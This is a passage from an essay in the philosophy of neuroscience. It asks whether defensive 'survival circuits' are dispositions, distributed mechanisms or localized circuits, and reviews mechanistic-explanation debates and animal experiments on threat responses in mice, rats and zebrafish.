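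Pessoa infers that networks overlap and change. He and his colleagues give each region a degree of membership in several networks rather than assigning it to one, and those degrees shift with what the person or animal is doing. His example closest to defence is extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a tone that no longer predicts a shock. Pessoa argues that the amygdala, the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, jointly determine whether the animal responds. He objects to textbook accounts in which the medial prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala from the top down, because the amygdala also sends signals to the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus sends signals to both.

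Pessoa concludes that "emotion is a large-scale network property of brain function", and that in an important sense the brain has no specialised emotion circuits, because the boundary between emotion and everything else is ill defined. Human imaging offers similar evidence. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) reports that the amygdala's response is not enough to characterise fear, and that no single brain network, as currently defined, is enough to characterise any emotion category. Pessoa does not expect networks to map neatly onto functions either. In *Emotion beyond brain regions*, published in Emotion Researcher, he warns against labelling networks with specific functions, since each network can have several functions and each function can involve several networks.

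This work bears less directly on survival circuits than it might seem to, because its subject is emotion. LeDoux would say that some of the widespread brain activity in a frightened person produces a conscious feeling, which is not the survival circuit's function. Dense connections also don't show that every connection matters to a given response. Pessoa himself says that neuroscientists don't yet know how often the positive and negative signals found in one region converge on the same neurons, and how often they belong to separate, neighbouring neurons. If they usually belong to separate neurons, LeDoux's reply about cells and regions would answer much of Pessoa's case.

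Still, one of Pessoa's remarks comes closer to the dispositional view than anything in Barrett's or Headley's work. In a summary of his book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, he writes that "emotion" and "cognition" may serve as labels for certain behaviours but won't correspond cleanly to separate pieces of the brain. Someone could say the same of "defence", and add that the label applies to an animal whenever its behaviour is organised in the right way.

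### What the criterion has to specify

"The right organisation" is too vague to test. A usable criterion has to fix a set of threats T, a range of conditions C, and, for each threat t in each condition c, the set R(t, c) of responses that would suit the occasion. It also needs a required reliability r. A creature then has a defensive disposition over T and C if, for every t in T and every c in C,

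P(response in R(t, c), if t were to occur in c) ≥ r,

and if it rarely makes defensive responses to harmless things in the same conditions. The second requirement excludes a creature that hides all the time. The words "if t were to occur" make this a claim about what the creature would do, including in conditions it never meets.

Which threats belong in T is partly a biological question. Rats are born ready to respond to predator odours, very loud sounds and bright open spaces, while monkeys and humans respond readily to snakes and spiders. Some harms fall outside defence as researchers usually understand it. Fanselow points out that a rat made ill by a new flavour comes to dislike it but doesn't freeze or flee as it would from a predator, and he puts toxin avoidance in a different system. A criterion that included all harms would therefore combine what a biologist might see as two separate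 dispositions.

The responses must be specified just as carefully. In Mobbs's exchange, the neuroscientist Kay Tye describes a deer that hears a twig snap. If the predator is far away or out of sight, the deer may do best to hide or freeze. At a middle distance it should run, and if the predator is attacking it should fight. On open ground with nowhere for a predator to hide, it can go on grazing. So R(t, c) has to change with the distance of the danger, and in the open-ground case it contains no defensive response. For an animal, it should also include the bodily changes and learning that LeDoux counts among a survival circuit's effects.

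A suitable response need not succeed every time. Fanselow says that defensive reactions evolved because they usually worked over many generations, and that a particular instance may be useless or even harmful. Freezing does nothing for a rat about to be shocked through the floor, but that shouldn't count as a gap in the rat's defences. So "suit" has to mean that the response is of a kind that tends to protect against that threat in those conditions.

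Reliability creates a similar difficulty. LeDoux notes that at some point the need for food overrides defensive vigilance, and the animal forages despite the danger. A starving mouse that leaves its burrow with an owl nearby has not lost its defensive disposition, and the criterion can allow for this by including hunger in the conditions. But if conditions can be added after the fact, every failure can be excused, and no observation could count against the claim. The claim is testable only if T, C and R are fixed before anyone looks at the results.

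Whether a system meets the criterion depends largely on the range C. The light-following creature passes or fails depending on whether C includes a lit hazard. The creature with a hundred separate reflexes passes over any range its reflexes cover, and critics take this as a sign that behaviour alone is not enough. The wider C is, the harder it is for a system to pass by luck.

### Why a good record is not yet a disposition

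The imaginary creature's success in a thousand tests is good evidence of how it would perform in similar conditions. Suppose the observers chose each test at random from a fixed range of conditions. If the creature failed in more than about 3 in 1,000 cases across that range, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The observers can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

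A perfect record in a thousand tests doesn't justify confidence about conditions outside the tested range. Even within that range, it supports only a low average failure rate, and a creature with a very low average might still fail every time in some rare condition the tests missed. The criterion requires reliability in every condition, so no finite record can establish that a creature meets it without further assumptions. A creature that stored a list of the thousand test situations with the correct movement for each would have the same perfect record, but it might do nothing sensible in the next situation.

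An animal can also have the disposition without any record. A mouse raised in a cage is ready to defend itself against a predator's smell before it has ever met one. Even a long record can be misleading if it comes from a narrow set of tests. An observer who had tested rats only in small boxes might conclude that threats make rats freeze, without finding out what the same rats would do if they could reach a tunnel. Barrett and Finlay make this complaint about much of the laboratory work.

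Better behavioural tests can help. Experimenters can separate things that normally go together, for example by putting the hazard in the light or by presenting a kind of threat the animal has never met. The history of a species also provides some evidence, because natural selection has in effect tested its ancestors in the many conditions they met, though not in others.

Evidence can also come from inside the animal. We can be confident that a glass nobody has struck is fragile partly because we know what glass is made of. Likewise, an experimenter who knows that rats recognise cats by particular chemicals in their odour can predict that a rat will treat a harmless cloth carrying those chemicals as a threat. Someone who holds the dispositional view can accept this kind of evidence, as long as they treat it as evidence for the disposition and not as part of what it is to have one. So in practice,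 establishing that a creature would defend itself in untested conditions may require many of the same experiments as looking for the mechanism.

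## The view that the mechanism may be spread out

On the dispositional view, facts about an animal's insides are only evidence that it would defend itself. On the intermediate view, some of those facts are part of what it is to have a survival circuit. An animal has one, on this view, only if parts inside it detect threats and cause and coordinate its defensive responses, so that an experimenter who could change those parts would change how the animal defends itself. The parts may be anywhere in the nervous system and may do other jobs as well.

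This view is less demanding than one that requires a dedicated pathway. But if a mechanism's parts can be anywhere and do several things, it is hard to say what the word "mechanism" still excludes. Philosophers of science have argued about this since at least 2012, mostly using vision, movement and memory as examples.

### Decomposition and localization

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, describe how biologists usually explain a complex system. They decompose what the system does into a few simpler operations that would together produce it, and they localize each operation by assigning it to a component that performs it. For a mouse's defences, the operations might be recognising a predator, weighing the danger against hunger, and choosing between freezing and running. Localization would mean finding out which cells perform each one.

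Bechtel and Richardson say that a functional unit may be spread through the system, so localization in this sense doesn't require a component to sit in one place. They also say that researchers can sometimes show that a component exists, by selectively disrupting its operation, before they can identify it. Someone could therefore localize threat recognition in cells scattered across the whole brain, as long as only those cells do the recognizing.

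They also make the stronger assumption that each component has its own intrinsic function, which researchers can understand by studying the component in isolation. A part can still have several uses under this assumption. A group of cells might signal "large object approaching fast" in the same way whether a bird is dodging a hawk or landing on a branch. The assumption fails only when what the cells signal, not just how the bird uses it, depends on the rest of the brain.

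Systems differ in how far they can be decomposed into parts that work separately. Bechtel and Richardson call a system a component system if its parts interact but each works mainly by its own principles. Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, and illustrated them with a building whose rooms are well but imperfectly insulated. Each room settles quickly to its own temperature, and the building as a whole evens out slowly. We can predict the next few minutes in one room without considering the others, and we need only each room's average temperature to predict the next day. In integrated systems, by contrast, the organisation of the whole helps determine what each part does. Mitochondria, the cell's energy producers, were once independent organisms, but we can't now understand how they work without considering the cell around them. Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition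 as a working assumption, and think researchers often learn more when it fails than when it succeeds.

They also warn against inferring a part's function from the effects of removing it. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio hum, although the resistor is not a hum suppressor. This warning matters for the intermediate view because that view relies on interventions. Depriving a rat of oxygen would stop it freezing at a tone, but its lungs are not part of its defence mechanism. To include a part in the mechanism, we need some account of what it contributes to defence when the animal is functioning normally.

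### Silberstein and Chemero's dilemma

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), Silberstein and Chemero argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. These explanations appeal to the pattern of connections in a whole network, or to how its activity changes over time. Philosophers who think all biological explanation is mechanistic must then either admit that these are counterexamples or stretch the idea of a mechanism to include them. In a 2012 version of the paper, Silberstein and Chemero say that the violations hold on any non-trivial reading of "localization" and "decomposition".

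In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, Silberstein (2021) thinks mechanists risk making their philosophy trivial if they stretch the idea of a mechanism so far that they no longer explain a whole by what composes it. Explaining a whole this way is supposed to distinguish mechanistic explanations from merely causal ones.

The intermediate view of survival circuits faces a dilemma about what counts as a mechanism. Suppose an animal's defences depend on the organisation of its entire nervous system. If a mechanism requires strict decomposition and localization, the animal has no defensive mechanism, and the intermediate view excludes the very kind of case it was meant to include. If any internal process that leads to defence counts as a mechanism, every reliably defensive animal has one, because something inside it must account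 for its reliability. The intermediate view would then add nothing to the dispositional view.

Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, replies that localization and decomposition are methods for studying mechanisms, not features of mechanisms themselves. A mechanism might have scattered parts that behave differently in different contexts, and it would exist even if nobody managed to take it apart. This seems right, so failing to localize a defensive mechanism doesn't show that there isn't one. But it leaves open how loosely we should use the word "mechanism". In Hochstein's own hard case, someone could swap the molecules in a flowing liquid without changing the flow, so it is unclear whether the molecules form a mechanism for it. A defensive state that worked like the temperature of a gas would be an equally unclear case.

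### Bechtel on parts that depend on the whole

In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* (2012), Bechtel accepts much of the critics' description of the brain. In the visual system, as many connections run backwards through the supposed stages of processing as run forwards, and even more run sideways. Simon's picture, in which each stage finishes its work and passes on the result, is therefore a poor model.

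He prefers to describe the brain as a small-world network. Two measurements define this kind of organisation:

- The clustering coefficient is the share of the possible connections among a unit's neighbours that actually exist. It is high when neighbouring units are densely connected, so that they can work together on a specialised task.
- The characteristic path length is the average number of connections on the shortest route between two units. It is low when activity anywhere can quickly affect activity elsewhere.

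A regular grid has high clustering but long paths, while a randomly wired network has short paths but little clustering. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that rewiring a few connections in a regular grid greatly shortens the paths but keeps most of the clustering. They found this combination of short paths and high clustering in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and later researchers found it in the cortex of macaques and cats.

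Clusters in a small-world network can specialise, but the rest of the network can change how they work. Bechtel's example is area MT, a part of the visual cortex. Lesions, recordings and stimulation show that MT helps an animal detect motion, but its processing also depends on rhythms in the thalamus, which differ between alert wakefulness and drowsiness. Saying that MT detects motion is therefore a first approximation, which researchers have to correct by working out how activity elsewhere alters MT's processing.

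Bechtel calls the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers represent the parts by variables and write equations for how each variable changes, including its dependence on the others. One model that he describes, by Pulin Gong and Cees van Leeuwen, shows how this works. Left alone, a unit with activity x would next have activity f(x) = 1 − ax². In the network, the activity of unit i at the next step is

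xᵢ(n + 1) = (1 − ε) f(xᵢ(n)) + (ε / Mᵢ) Σⱼ f(xⱼ(n)),

where the sum runs over the Mᵢ units connected to unit i, and ε sets how strongly they influence it. In the simulations ε was 0.5, so half of each unit's next value came from its neighbours. Nobody could predict a unit by studying it alone. But each unit still has its own equation, and we can calculate what would happen if someone changed that unit or cut one of its connections. The model can also produce specialised clusters by itself. When the researchers repeatedly replaced each unit's least synchronised connection with a link to the unit it was most in step with, a random network became a small-world network.

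This is a good answer to the claim that interaction makes it impossible to refer to parts. It also gives "mechanism" some content. A model of a rat might have a single variable for its "level of defence", which rises with danger and makes freezing more likely. That model would not be mechanistic until someone said what in the rat the variable stood for. But anyone can divide a brain into arbitrary pieces and write an equation for each, so a variable in an equation doesn't show that a part makes a distinctive contribution.

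### Burnston on parts that change function

In *Getting over Atomism*, Daniel Burnston agrees with the critics that mechanists would empty their view of content if they gave up decomposition, but he denies that complex systems force them to do so. He thinks complexity refutes only "atomism", the idea that we can specify what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and then explain the whole from these fixed functions.

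Burnston calls his alternative contextualism. A brain is decomposable, in his sense, if we can say what function a part performs in a given context, and if the functions of different parts vary in different ways as the context changes.

The visual area MT illustrates why he thinks this is necessary. MT represents depth as well as motion, and stimulating it alters a monkey's judgements of how far away something is. LeDoux defends the amygdala by arguing that an area with two functions may contain separate cells for each, but this doesn't work for MT, because about 94 per cent of its cells are selective for both motion and depth. We can still say what MT contributes. It represents motion in some contexts and depth in others, while V4, another visual area, has a different range of functions.

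In an experiment by Ryan Canolty and colleagues, monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling the activity of cells in their motor cortex. The same cells took part in both tasks, but each cell's firing was related to a background electrical rhythm differently in the two tasks, and the pattern for each task recurred whenever the monkey returned to it. Burnston compares this with radio, where the carrier frequency distinguishes signals that would otherwise overlap. He acknowledges that most of his evidence is correlational, but researchers have begun to intervene. In one experiment, interrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of mice impaired their ability to encode memories.

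A complete explanation must also include how the brain switches between contexts. Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), imagines a board on which a ball bounces between pegs, with a hidden lever that rearranges them. Pulling the lever changes every path the ball might take, but the lever and its gears explain the change, and collisions with pegs explain each path. He thinks neuroscientists look for something similar, a mechanism that recognises the context and reorganises the rest of the system. In one of his examples, an animal that has learned to fear a signal may stop fearing it in one place but not in another, and damage to the hippocampus disrupts this. The hippocampus seems to recognise the context and to control which learned associations the amygdala acts on.

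Contextualism might seem too permissive, since it could produce a new mechanism for every situation. Burnston replies that many functions hold across a range of contexts, as when MT represents depth in both still and moving objects, and that researchers have to discover how wide the range is. Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love object that if a part's function depends on its context, and other parts set that context, an explanation may have to keep expanding to include earlier and earlier causes. Burnston accepts that some systems might be so tightly integrated that nobody could separate a mechanism from its surroundings, and thinks researchers have to study each system to find out.

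Burnston avoids the dilemma, mainly because a system could fail his test. The neuroscientist Karl Lashley believed that, outside the primary sensory and motor areas, performance declined in proportion to how much cortex an animal lost, regardless of which part. If he had been right, the parts of these areas would have no distinct profiles and we couldn't decompose them, but researchers have since found far more specialisation than he expected. For defence, the test would be whether some parts contribute differently from others when the animal faces a threat, even if the same parts do something else while it feeds.

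As with the dispositional criterion, this reply works only if researchers fix the contexts beforehand. If they can declare a new context whenever a part behaves unexpectedly, no result could fail the test. A study of defence could reasonably use hunger, sleep and the distance of a predator as contexts.

In the imagined creature, every cell contributes a little to escape and a little to everything else. If the cells' contributions differ, and escape depends on how they combine, the creature has a distributed mechanism. If the cells are as interchangeable as molecules in a gas, there is nothing to decompose by Burnston's test. An experimenter might still change escape by raising or lowering the cells' average activity. A defender of the intermediate view could count that average as a cause of defence, but calling the cells a mechanism would then mean considerably less than it does for Bechtel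 or Burnston.

### One cause, or only a sum

If researchers found a set of parts that together produce all of an animal's defensive responses, they could still ask whether these parts make up one survival circuit or many unrelated ones. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino's distinction between latent and emergent variables, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?* (2018), helps here. A latent variable is an unobserved condition that causes the responses we observe, while an emergent variable is made up of those responses and does not cause them.

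Influenza is like a latent variable, because it causes the fever, cough and aches. Socioeconomic status, as researchers often calculate it, is an emergent variable that combines income, education and occupation. Curing the flu removes all its symptoms, but a pay rise increases someone's status without giving them any more schooling. In symbols, a latent variable L contributes to every response,

Rᵢ = aᵢL + eᵢ,

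where aᵢ is the strength of its effect on response i and eᵢ covers all the other influences. An emergent variable is only a weighted sum, E = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. Changing L changes all the responses that depend on it, whereas the only way to change E is to change one of the responses in the sum.

Scarantino addresses a dispute about emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman thought that each basic emotion, such as fear or anger, has an evolved "affect programme", a latent variable that many situations can trigger. Once triggered, the programme produces a fairly rigid cascade of facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. If so, each emotion should have its own bodily signature, with responses that reliably occur together. Researchers have not found such signatures for the emotions as we ordinarily name them. Barrett and other psychologists concluded that emotions emerge from these responses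 instead of causing them.

Scarantino still holds that affect programmes cause emotional responses, but not rigidly. In his probabilistic version, a programme makes certain kinds of action more urgent, and learning affects both what triggers it and which responses follow. He expects automatic responses only in rare emergencies, such as when an object suddenly looms. He also thinks ordinary categories like "fear" are too mixed to have a single signature, so he studies a narrower category, "basic fear", much as psychologists divided memory into short-term and long-term memory.

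An invented example shows how weak the resulting pattern could be. Suppose that an animal is in a defensive state half the time. Freezing and a stress response each have a 60 per cent chance of occurring when it is in this state and a 10 per cent chance when it isn't, and nothing else links them. Each will occur 35 per cent of the time, and they will occur together 18.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent if they were unrelated. The correlation between them is only about 0.27, even though they share a cause. A researcher expecting a fixed cascade might conclude that they have no common cause.

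But a latent variable that need not produce any particular response is hard to refute, because almost any pattern of responses will fit some choice of probabilities. A stronger correlation between responses would not prove a common cause inside the animal either, because two unconnected reflexes will often occur together if the same predator sets off both. It would be much better evidence if an experimenter activated the proposed mechanism when there was no threat and several defensive responses became more likely at once.

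Scarantino uses the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of "homeostatic property clusters" to explain what makes basic fear a real category despite this variation. These clusters are kinds whose members tend to share many properties because underlying mechanisms keep the properties together, though imperfectly. Biological species are the usual example. No single trait is necessary for being a tiger, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Scarantino thinks basic emotions are clusters of properties held together by affect programmes.

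Survival circuits might also be a kind defined by a cluster of typical features. Being compact and serving only defence could then be typical of defence circuits without being necessary, and an animal that lacked both features could still have a circuit. The disadvantage is that a cluster has no sharp boundary, so in some cases biologists couldn't say whether an animal had a survival circuit.

Like LeDoux, Scarantino describes special-purpose mechanisms below the cortex that produce a body-wide state, while more general cognitive systems adapt the animal's behaviour to the circumstances. They disagree mainly over whether to call these mechanisms emotions, since Scarantino does not require emotions to involve conscious feelings. He is also more confident than LeDoux that the body-wide state causes behaviour. Scarantino does not argue for distributed mechanisms, but a latent variable does not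 need a compact or dedicated basis. Parts spread across a whole brain could jointly cause many defensive responses, and the arithmetic would be the same.

The intermediate view excludes a collection of unconnected reactions. In the creature with a hundred separate reflexes, each reflex has a mechanism, but nothing coordinates them. The creature's "defensive state" is at most an emergent variable, a count of how many reflexes are active. If the creature meets two hazards at once, its reflex to one may drive it into the other.

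The case is less clear if the reflexes influence one another. Suppose that each reflex, when active, inhibits feeding and any escape movement that conflicts with its own. The creature now coordinates its defences, but no single internal condition causes all the responses. It has no latent variable of the kind Scarantino describes, yet its interacting parts together organise its defence, which is all the intermediate view requires.

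## What animal experiments show about defence circuits

The intermediate view allows the parts of a defence mechanism to be spread out, but only experiments can show how spread out they are in real animals. LeDoux took the concept of a survival circuit from the mammalian brain, so if that brain has no compact or dedicated mechanism for defence, it would be odd to require one in a jellyfish or a trained network.

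Besides tracing the route from tone to freezing, experimenters have switched small groups of cells on and off in mice, destroyed single neurons in fish, and mapped one threat memory across 247 regions of the mouse brain. Defence looks concentrated in some of these results and scattered in others, partly because the experiments bear on different senses of "locatable".

### Switching on defence in the hypothalamus

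Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, studied neurons in the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, which is on the pathway for predator odours. These neurons have a genetic marker, SF1, that no other cells in the hypothalamus or amygdala have. The researchers used the marker to make only these neurons sensitive to light, then switched them on through an optical fibre while each mouse was in its home cage with no threat nearby.

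The mice froze within about half a second. After freezing for about eight seconds, roughly half of them began running fast and jumping, much as rodents do when shocked. Causing this burst took about five times as much light as causing freezing. Light too weak to reliably cause either response still made mice leave the side of a box where it came on. Switching on the neurons also interrupted feeding, mating and fighting, and nearly doubled the level of a stress hormone in the blood. Some effects outlasted the light. When it went off, mice that had been freezing moved quickly round the edge of the cage and took up to a minute to settle. Mice given strong light in a place they had preferred avoided that place afterwards, and about 38 per cent of this avoidance remained a day later.

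This is close to the evidence that Scarantino's latent variable requires, since one intervention made many defensive responses more likely when there was no threat. It bears on two senses of "locatable". Experimenters could change defence by acting on a small, identifiable set of cells, and a single quantity, how strongly those cells were active, largely predicted whether a mouse would withdraw, freeze or run. The second point is weaker, because the light activated the cells together in a way no predator would.

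The researchers killed more than 90 per cent of the SF1 neurons in other mice, and the neighbouring cells they counted were still intact. These mice spent much more time close to a caged rat, and some hung on to the mesh and tried to poke their noses through it. They were less anxious in three standard tests. They were also slower to learn to freeze at a tone that predicted a shock, although they eventually froze as much as other mice. But when a dark shape expanded overhead, like the shadow of a diving bird, they fled or froze normally.

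The result with the shadow means that these neurons can't be the mouse's only defence circuit. The other results complicate the double dissociation in the hypothalamus, which is part of the case for dedicated pathways. The earlier researchers had silenced these SF1 neurons with a drug, which also left the mice's response to a shock intact. Kunwar and colleagues suggest that killing the cells removes their function more thoroughly than the drug did. If so, the cells serve defence in general more than defence against predators.

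SF1 neurons in this part of the hypothalamus may not serve defence alone, either. They also respond to leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, and help to regulate body weight. Different SF1 neurons might do the two jobs, but we can't tell from the genetic marker.

It is also unclear where in the brain the defensive state is. SF1 neurons send fibres to the periaqueductal gray, the anterior hypothalamus and several other regions, and Kunwar and colleagues accept that the lasting effects could arise in any of these. Another group found that mice became immobile when the fibres to the periaqueductal gray were activated, and tried to escape when the fibres to the anterior hypothalamus were activated. But single neurons send branches to both regions, so it isn't obvious how the brain could use one route without the other.

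### Routes that divide and routes that meet

A mouse's response to a looming shadow depends on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the eye. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, showed an expanding dark disc to 58 male mice. Forty-four dashed away and then froze, while 14 froze at once. Individual mice responded the same way when they saw the disc again.

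The researchers then blocked the output of one class of neurons in the colliculus. The mice still responded, but they escaped more slowly and froze less completely. Their choice of response hardly changed, as 17 of 27 treated mice dashed first, compared with 19 of 27 controls. These neurons therefore seem to affect how strongly a mouse responds, while something else determines which of the two patterns it shows.

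The same class of neurons feeds two routes. One leads to the parabigeminal nucleus, also in the midbrain, and the other to a part of the thalamus that sends signals on to the amygdala. Very few of the neurons send fibres to both. Activating the first route produced escape followed by freezing, and activating the second produced freezing alone. When the researchers inactivated either destination on both sides of the brain, the mice mainly showed the response associated with the other route.

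An experimenter can shift a mouse from one defensive response to another under the same threat, which supports separability at a fine grain. It is less clear that the routes are dedicated to defence. The neurons in the colliculus responded to a virtual ball moving in any of six directions, though most strongly when it was heading for the eye. The colliculus also turns the animal towards things that interest it.

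Elsewhere, routes that begin separately converge. The premammillary nucleus lies on the route for predator odours, but it also helps control escape from at least one other kind of threat. Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor*, exposed mice to a live rat on a harness and, on another day, to a metal grid that had given them a shock the day before. One class of cells in the nucleus became more active when mice fled either threat and less active when they froze. The cells' activity predicted an escape several seconds before it began, but did not predict when a mouse would move away from a toy rat. Inhibiting the cells made mice flee more slowly from both the rat and the grid. These cells are specialised by response, whereas Silva and colleagues emphasise specialisation by threat.

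Signoret-Genest, Schukraft and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated cardio-behavioral responses to threat define defensive states*, found that the periaqueductal gray, further down in the brain, also links bodily and behavioural responses to threat. In their mice, freezing and a slower heartbeat usually occurred together, and activating one type of cell in this region produced both. Some lesions separate the bodily response from freezing, as LeDoux's did in the rat, but other interventions affect both together.

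The response varied more than this suggests. How much the heart slowed depended on conditions that changed over minutes, including how fast it could beat at that point in the session. When mice heard the threatening tone after a long rest in their home cage, they froze and their hearts sped up. A small set of variables might still describe this system, but a single "level of fear" would not.

The circuitry that helps choose between responses looks the least dedicated to defence. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, taught mice that two tones in succession led to a shock. The mice mostly froze at the first tone and fled at the second. Activating striatal cells that receive signals from the prefrontal cortex made the mice respond faster to the more imminent danger, but only for one of the two main cell types. This part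 of the striatum also helps animals learn habits, pursue goals and start all sorts of actions, so it contributes to defence but is not specific to it.

### Removing neurons from a fish

Fish may have the most concentrated defence mechanism of any vertebrate. Two giant neurons, the Mauthner cells, sit in the hindbrain, one on each side. A single electrical impulse from one cell contracts the muscles along the opposite side of the body, which bends the fish into a C shape and propels it away from danger.

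When experimenters killed these cells, however, fish still made some escapes that were just as fast. *The archerfish predictive C-start*, a 2023 paper, lists many such studies. The natural conclusion was that smaller neurons could also produce these escapes, so even this behaviour had a distributed, or at least redundant, mechanism.

Hecker, Schulze and colleagues showed in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain* that killing the body of a Mauthner cell leaves its axon, the long fibre that carries the impulse, alive and able to drive escapes for a long time. When they removed the axon on one side, the fish permanently lost the rapid escapes that depended on it. Fish without the cell's output also fared worse against a real predator. Earlier experimenters had seen the function survive and inferred that it was spread over other parts, but they had not completely removed the cell they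 were testing.

Larval zebrafish also have a slower escape, which can start 16 to 50 milliseconds after a sound, whereas the Mauthner escape starts within 12. The slower escape is more variable, and a fish can steer it. In *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish*, Marquart, Tabor and colleagues (2019) searched for the neurons behind it by killing different sets of cells in 28 genetically modified lines of fish. In three lines the slower escape became less than half as frequent, and the sets of cells killed in those lines overlapped in a single cluster of about 19 neurons on each side of the hindbrain.

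Destroying the whole cluster with a laser abolished the slower escape at every loudness tested. When only one half was destroyed, more than 80 per cent of the remaining slower escapes went towards the intact side. Activating the cluster with light produced a movement in about 55 per cent of trials, and around half of those movements looked like escapes. The cluster is entirely separate from the Mauthner pathway.

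The cluster's connections explain why the slower escape is more flexible. Its neurons have no direct contact with the auditory nerve or with most of the motor neurons that bend the body, so signals take a longer route, which gives other information time to influence the movement. When the researchers lit one spot in a dark arena and then played a sound, the slow escapes veered towards the light and the fast ones did not. A flexible response can therefore still depend on a small group of neurons, although visual and auditory signals must reach them through a wider network. *A cerebellar-prepontine circuit for tonic immobility triggered by an inescapable threat* (2022) traces prolonged immobility, another defensive response, to a nearby region.

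Zebrafish also provide one of the best examples of a distributed mechanism for defence. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (Arruda Da Costa E. Silva, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Matthew Lovett-Barron and his colleagues, who recorded from the hypothalamus of larvae under conditions that threatened their internal balance. Neuroscientists usually classify hypothalamic cells by the signalling chemicals they make. The threat responses were spread across nine of these classes, and interventions on several classes had similar effects on behaviour. The cells converged on brainstem neurons that drive swimming.

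This looks like the degeneracy that Barrett and Finlay proposed. It also has a definite structure, because the signals converge before they reach the muscles. An experimenter could not find the defence population by looking for one cell type, but could still identify the contributing cells and intervene on them, as the intermediate view requires.

### Threat learning after amygdala damage

Damage to the amygdala pathway disrupts threat learning, but some learning can return. *The regulative role and mechanism of BNST in anxiety disorder*, a 2024 review, reports that when the basolateral amygdala is not working, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis can support fear learning if the animal gets more training. This fits LeDoux's reply to Killcross about the effects of unusually long training. The amygdala pathway is therefore the normal and more efficient route for this learning, but rats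 have at least one other.

The parts an animal needs also depend on what it has to do. The tone signal enters the amygdala through the lateral nucleus, so damage there should affect every learned response to the tone. In *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses* (2018), rats received lesions four weeks after training. Those with damage to the lateral nucleus still moved away from the threatening cue. Thirteen rats with damage to the basal nucleus did not, and behaved much like rats that had never learned about the cue.

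The basal nucleus looks essential for avoiding an old cue in that experiment, but not for learning to fear a new one in another. Jordão, Onishi and Xavier (2015), in *Pre-Training Reversible Inactivation of the Basal Amygdala*, temporarily shut the nucleus down with a drug while rats learned that a tone and a place predicted shock. Later, with the nucleus working again, the rats' fear of the place was impaired, but their fear of the tone was normal. A list of "parts necessary for defence" would therefore have to specify the threat, the response and the time since learning, much as the dispositional criterion had to specify its threats and conditions.

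A few people have lost most of the amygdala on both sides to Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. According to *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* (2016), one such patient could not acquire conditioned responses to unpleasant stimuli, but patients like her can still have panic attacks, spontaneously or after inhaling carbon dioxide. The paper also suggests that an intact amygdala may help to inhibit panic. Carbon dioxide signals a danger of suffocation from inside the body, and the brain can evidently respond to it without the amygdala.

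Amygdala lesions do impair other defensive functions. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, asked people to search for a face in a crowd. The 16 healthy participants found angry faces faster than happy ones, while two patients with amygdala lesions found happy faces faster. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* (2017) found less anxiety-like behaviour in identical twins with the disease than in 17 healthy women.

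The evidence from these patients is limited. The two pairs are apparently the same two women, so the papers don't provide independent samples. The disease also damages the amygdala slowly and from an early age, so the patients' brains may have reorganised around the loss. The cases show that a human brain can produce some defensive responses without the amygdala, but they are poor evidence of which regions produce those responses in an undamaged brain.

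### One threat memory in many regions

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for every place in the mouse brain that holds part of a single memory, in this case the memory of a cage where the animal received shocks (*Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*). An engram is the lasting change that stores a memory, and the neurons that carry it should be active both when the animal learns and when it remembers.

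The researchers used mice whose recently active neurons could be made to glow, and counted the glowing cells in 247 brain regions. One group of mice stayed in the home cage, another learned about the shocks, and a third returned to the cage where it had been shocked a day after learning. A region scored higher the more its activity rose during learning, and lower the more its activity during remembering differed from its activity during learning. By this measure, 117 regions probably held part of the memory. In a stricter test, the researchers marked the cells that were active during learning and checked whether the same cells were active again three days later. This happened more often than chance would predict in 88 regions. About 60 per cent of the regions appeared on both lists.

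They then made the cells that had been active in learning sensitive to light in 12 regions, and shone light on them to try to trigger the memory. In nine of the regions, including the hippocampus, the basolateral amygdala, several parts of the thalamus and the periaqueductal gray, the light made the mice freeze in a harmless place. Activating randomly chosen cells in the newly identified regions had no such effect, so the freezing depended on which cells the light reached. The mice froze more when cells active in learning were activated in two regions at once than in one, and more still with three. Adding a fourth region made no further difference, and by then the mice froze about as much as they did when they remembered naturally.

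The memory is clearly not confined to one place, but it is harder to judge how much this shows about the defence mechanism. Remembering the cage involves recognising its walls and smell as well as expecting a shock, so some of the 117 regions may hold information about the place and have little to do with danger. The mapping cannot rule this out because it did not include mice that remembered a harmless cage. Roy and colleagues propose that comparison as a future experiment.

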